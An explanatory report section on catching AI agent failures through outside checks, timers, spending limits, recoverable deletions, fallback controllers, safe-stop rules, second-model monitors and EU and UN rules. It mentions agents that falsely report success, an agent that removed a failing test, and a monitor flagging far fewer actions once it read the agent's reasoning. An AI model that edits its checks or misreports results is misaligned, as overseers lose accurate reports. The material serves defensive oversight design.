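A separate shutdown module like the one Carey proposed still needs a trigger, but the trigger doesn't have to come from the agent. A database query can show whether a refund went through, a timer can end a run that has gone on too long, and a permission system can hold a deletion until a person approves it. None requires the agent to know it has failed, though each depends on something else that can go wrong.

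### Checking the state of the environment

A *state check* tests the environment for a condition that should hold if the task is going well. It might look up the payment record for a refund, run the test suite for a code change, or read a force sensor in the wrist of a robot carrying a cup. In the customer-service tests, agents falsely reported success in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the customer could check the phone independently.

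A check covers only what someone thought to include. The coding agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository had passed all 225 tests, because the tests covered the code but not where the agent pushed it. Comparing the pull request before and after would have exposed the mistake, but someone would have had to anticipate it.

Suppose an agent fails half its tasks, and a set of checks catches 90% of the failures without rejecting any successes. Of 1,000 runs, 550 pass, and 50 of those are failures. Running the same checks again finds none of the 50. The agent may also be able to change the checks, like the agent that removed a failing test, so tests are safer where the agent can't edit them.

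Some losses make no change in the environment that a check could detect. The matplotlib run was lost before the agent edited any of the library's code. A test for the bug would have failed just before the loss and just after it, as it would in any run until the agent fixes the bug. State checks are better at catching damage and false reports than at catching a lost chance of success.

### Timers and hard limits

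A *watchdog timer* counts down and restarts or halts a machine when it reaches zero. A working program keeps resetting the timer, so the timer runs out only if the program freezes. An agent that repeats a useless click for hours can also keep resetting the timer, so the timer may not stop it.

Hard limits on steps, time, spending or area apply whatever the agent is doing. An agent limited to paying out $200 a day can't make more than $200 of mistaken payments in a day, whether its confidence is 10% or 99%. The bank or payment system has to enforce the limit, since an agent may misread or ignore an instruction. A geographic boundary can keep a delivery robot off a motorway, but it won't prevent a collision inside the boundary.

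The lengths of past successful runs can help set a step limit. If 99% of them finished within 60 steps, a limit of 60 would stop about 1% of similar runs that would otherwise have succeeded. A high limit lets failed runs continue for a long time. The robot arm that got stuck against the microwave at about step 207 had a limit of 520, so it could continue for more than 300 further steps.

A rule against repetition can stop an agent sooner. Halting after five identical actions in a row would have stopped the web agent that repeated one action 92 times. But agents also repeated themselves in more than half of the runs on normal websites, so a rule that allowed no repeats would interrupt many ordinary runs.

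### Moving the point of no return

Engineers can also reduce the harm from late detection. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete 1,000 test accounts from its customer database. On Monday at 10:00, the agent uses the wrong filter, also deletes 40,000 real accounts, and reports success. The first customer complains on Wednesday at 10:00.

If the database erases records immediately and the company has no backup, the real accounts are gone two days before anyone knows. Now suppose the database instead hides deleted records and erases them after seven days.

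| | Immediate erasure | Recoverable for seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the accounts | Monday 10:00 | Monday 10:00 |
| Recovery becomes impossible | Monday 10:00 | Following Monday 10:00 |
| First complaint | Wednesday 10:00 | Wednesday 10:00 |
| Lag from loss to detection | 48 hours | −120 hours |
| Result | Accounts lost | A person can restore them |

The recoverable copy postponed the dead end by a week, but nobody noticed the mistake any sooner, and the agent's estimate was just as wrong. The agent's own point of no return may still be Monday at 10:00. An agent that believes the deletion worked won't restore anything, so somebody else has to notice the mistake.

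The choice of seven days matters. If the time until someone notices follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three days, the chance that nobody notices within w days is

$$P(\text{unnoticed after } w \text{ days}) = e^{-w/3}$$

Suppose the chance that a wrong deletion is still unnoticed is 9.7% after seven days and 0.005% after 30. Suppose also that 1% of deletions are wrong, that restoring the data costs $1,000 and that losing it costs $100,000. Mistakes then cost an average of $1,000 per deletion without a copy, $106 with a copy kept for seven days and $10 with a copy kept for 30 days. Real mistakes can stay hidden for much longer, especially in records that people open once a year.

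The company also needs to know that the backup can be restored, and the agent must not be able to erase the backup. If the same password gives access to both the database and its backup, one wrong command may destroy both. A backup also can't undo effects elsewhere. If deleting an account cancels a delivery, restoring the account may not bring the delivery back.

A delay can limit the harm from actions that can't be undone by restoring a saved copy. If a bank holds an agent's payments for an hour, people have an hour to cancel them. In the earlier bill-paying example, if the delay cuts the average loss from a wrong payment from $90 to $2, the confidence threshold falls from 90% to 17%, and an error in the agent's confidence matters much less.

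A company can also let an agent read a database but require a person's approval for every deletion. The request then depends on the kind of action rather than the agent's confidence. Designers still have to recognize which actions are irreversible, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them out of habit.

### Handing control to a fallback

Some machines can't wait for a person to investigate, so they need a *fallback controller*, usually a simpler program with well-understood behaviour, to take over from the learned policy. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, which switched between an experimental controller and a dedicated safety controller.

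Their own method uses the learned value function to decide when to switch. It keeps a record, v†, of the highest value that the critic has output so far in the run. The learned policy stays in control if the critic's current output beats that record by at least a small amount ν:

$$\hat V(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu$$

The new output then becomes the record. Without such an improvement, the learned policy keeps control for that step with probability ρₜ, and otherwise the fallback takes over. This probability prevents a brief dip in the critic's output from ending a good run, and it decreases over time.

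The guarantee holds because the fallback eventually takes permanent control. The critic can set only a limited number of new records. For example, if its output starts at 0.2 and can't exceed 1, and ν is 0.01, it can set at most 80. The method also requires the probabilities ρₜ to have a finite sum, so the exception applies only finitely many times. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from any state, so does the combined system.

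This proof requires the critic's output to have an upper limit, but not to be accurate. A critic that stays at 0.95 after a failure would never trigger an alarm set at 0.5, but under this rule the fallback soon takes over because staying at 0.95 is not an improvement.

Bolychev and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and on a cart that had to swing up a pole and balance it. They used learned policies from early, middle and late in training, with 30 trials for each setting. When they set ρₜ to zero, the system reached the goal in every trial. At higher settings, it earned more reward with the better-trained policies but sometimes missed the goal with the less-trained ones. The researchers attribute the misses to trials ending before the number of steps that the theory requires. In the highest setting, ρₜ was 0.95 × 0.9999ᵗ, so the learned policy still had about an 86% chance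 of keeping control after 1,000 steps, when the cart trials ended.

The proof also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state, which rules out a point of no return. This assumption is reasonable for a pendulum, since a controller can always swing it up again, but it fails when a cup has rolled off the table and out of a robot arm's reach. A fallback could then bring the arm safely to rest, but it couldn't complete the task.

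A fallback also needs accurate information. One that relied on Schiaparelli's wrong altitude would have had no better basis for landing than the original software.

### Stopping while a safe state is within reach

Where damage can be permanent, the fallback has to take over while it can still help. Engineers describe this limit in terms of reachability. A *safe set* contains the states in which a machine can remain without causing harm, such as a car parked off the road. Let R be the larger set of states from which the fallback can reach the safe set without causing harm on the way. A cautious rule permits an action only if every state it might lead to is also in R:

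$$a \text{ is allowed in } s \iff s' \in R \text{ for every possible next state } s'$$

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the calculation is simple. If v is the speed, δ the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration, the car can stop in time only if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

$$d > v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles set a target of at most 4 metres per second squared for deceleration in a controlled stop, but allow harder braking after a severe failure. At 72 kilometres per hour, with a half-second delay, stopping at that rate takes 60 metres, while braking twice as hard takes 35 metres. A vehicle 50 metres from an obstacle would therefore need to brake harder than the target to avoid a collision. At 30 metres, even braking twice as hard can't prevent one.

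This trigger works without an estimate of the chance of finishing the journey, but it depends on accurate figures for the distance and the brakes. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car must start braking at 60 metres instead of 35.

R can be hard to calculate for more complicated machines. Bolychev and colleagues note that related safety methods usually require knowledge of how the system moves, and often a new optimization at each step. Nobody has equivalent equations for a software project or a company's customer accounts. A backup is a rough substitute, because the company can return to an earlier state as long as the backup exists.

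Halting a machine doesn't always put it in a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a payment program may halt after taking money from one account but before adding it to another. Databases avoid the payment problem with a *transaction*, which groups changes so that either all take effect or none do. An agent can then stop between steps without losing the money.

The safe choice for a car depends on what has happened. Staying still would have prevented Cruise's robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian, but staying still in a fast motorway lane can cause another crash. A rule that always stops in the lane will sometimes be wrong, and so will a rule that always pulls over. Choosing correctly requires an accurate estimate of the situation, even if a separate signal triggered the stop.

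### When a second model adds information

A second model can watch the agent and raise an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether it misses the same failures. If the agent misses a share m₁ of its failures, the monitor misses a share m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose the agent's own estimate and a separate monitor each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, 4% of failures get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. With a correlation of 1, 20% do, and the monitor catches no failures that the agent's estimate misses.

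A monitor's evidence often matters more than its ability. If a robot's camera can't see inside its gripper, a better model or a second camera at the same angle won't show that the gripper is empty, but a simple force sensor could detect the missing weight. A model can also add information by opening a file the agent never read, or by checking each claim in a report against the agent's record.

Models from different companies may still make the same errors, as Kaddour and colleagues found with the three they tested. A monitor can also repeat the agent's mistake if it reads the agent's explanation. In Anthropic's 2026 report on incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations, a monitor flagged about 1% of one agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A database query avoids this problem because it doesn't take the agent's explanation as input.

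### What the rules require

The EU's rules for automated driving, as adopted in 2022, require a driving system to diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a failure prevents it from driving, it must carry out a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, stopping the car "in the safest possible place". Passengers must also have a way to request such a stop.

The car may leave that position only after confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone. A human operator can confirm this, but the wording also allows the system to rely on its own checks. The same is true of returning to normal driving after an accident. A car that misjudged a collision as Cruise's did might pass its own checks unless they could detect a person underneath.

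These rules are in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment lifted the limit on the number of vehicles that can be approved for automated valet parking.

Draft UN rules on automated driving would require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, and the EU, China, Japan and the United States support them (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to clarify that one requirement on faults covers any failure in the system's ability to drive, including faults in the driving system itself. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will take effect after six months, in late January 2027 at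 the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

China has published a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car performing the standard's minimal-risk manoeuvre should aim to stop safely at the roadside, or at least within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act currently requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or similar procedure to bring them to a halt "in a safe state". The overseers must also be able to detect malfunctions and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 doesn't specify what signal should prompt someone to press the button. If overseers see only the agent's reports, a false report of success gives them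 no reason to press it.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by certain EU product laws. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
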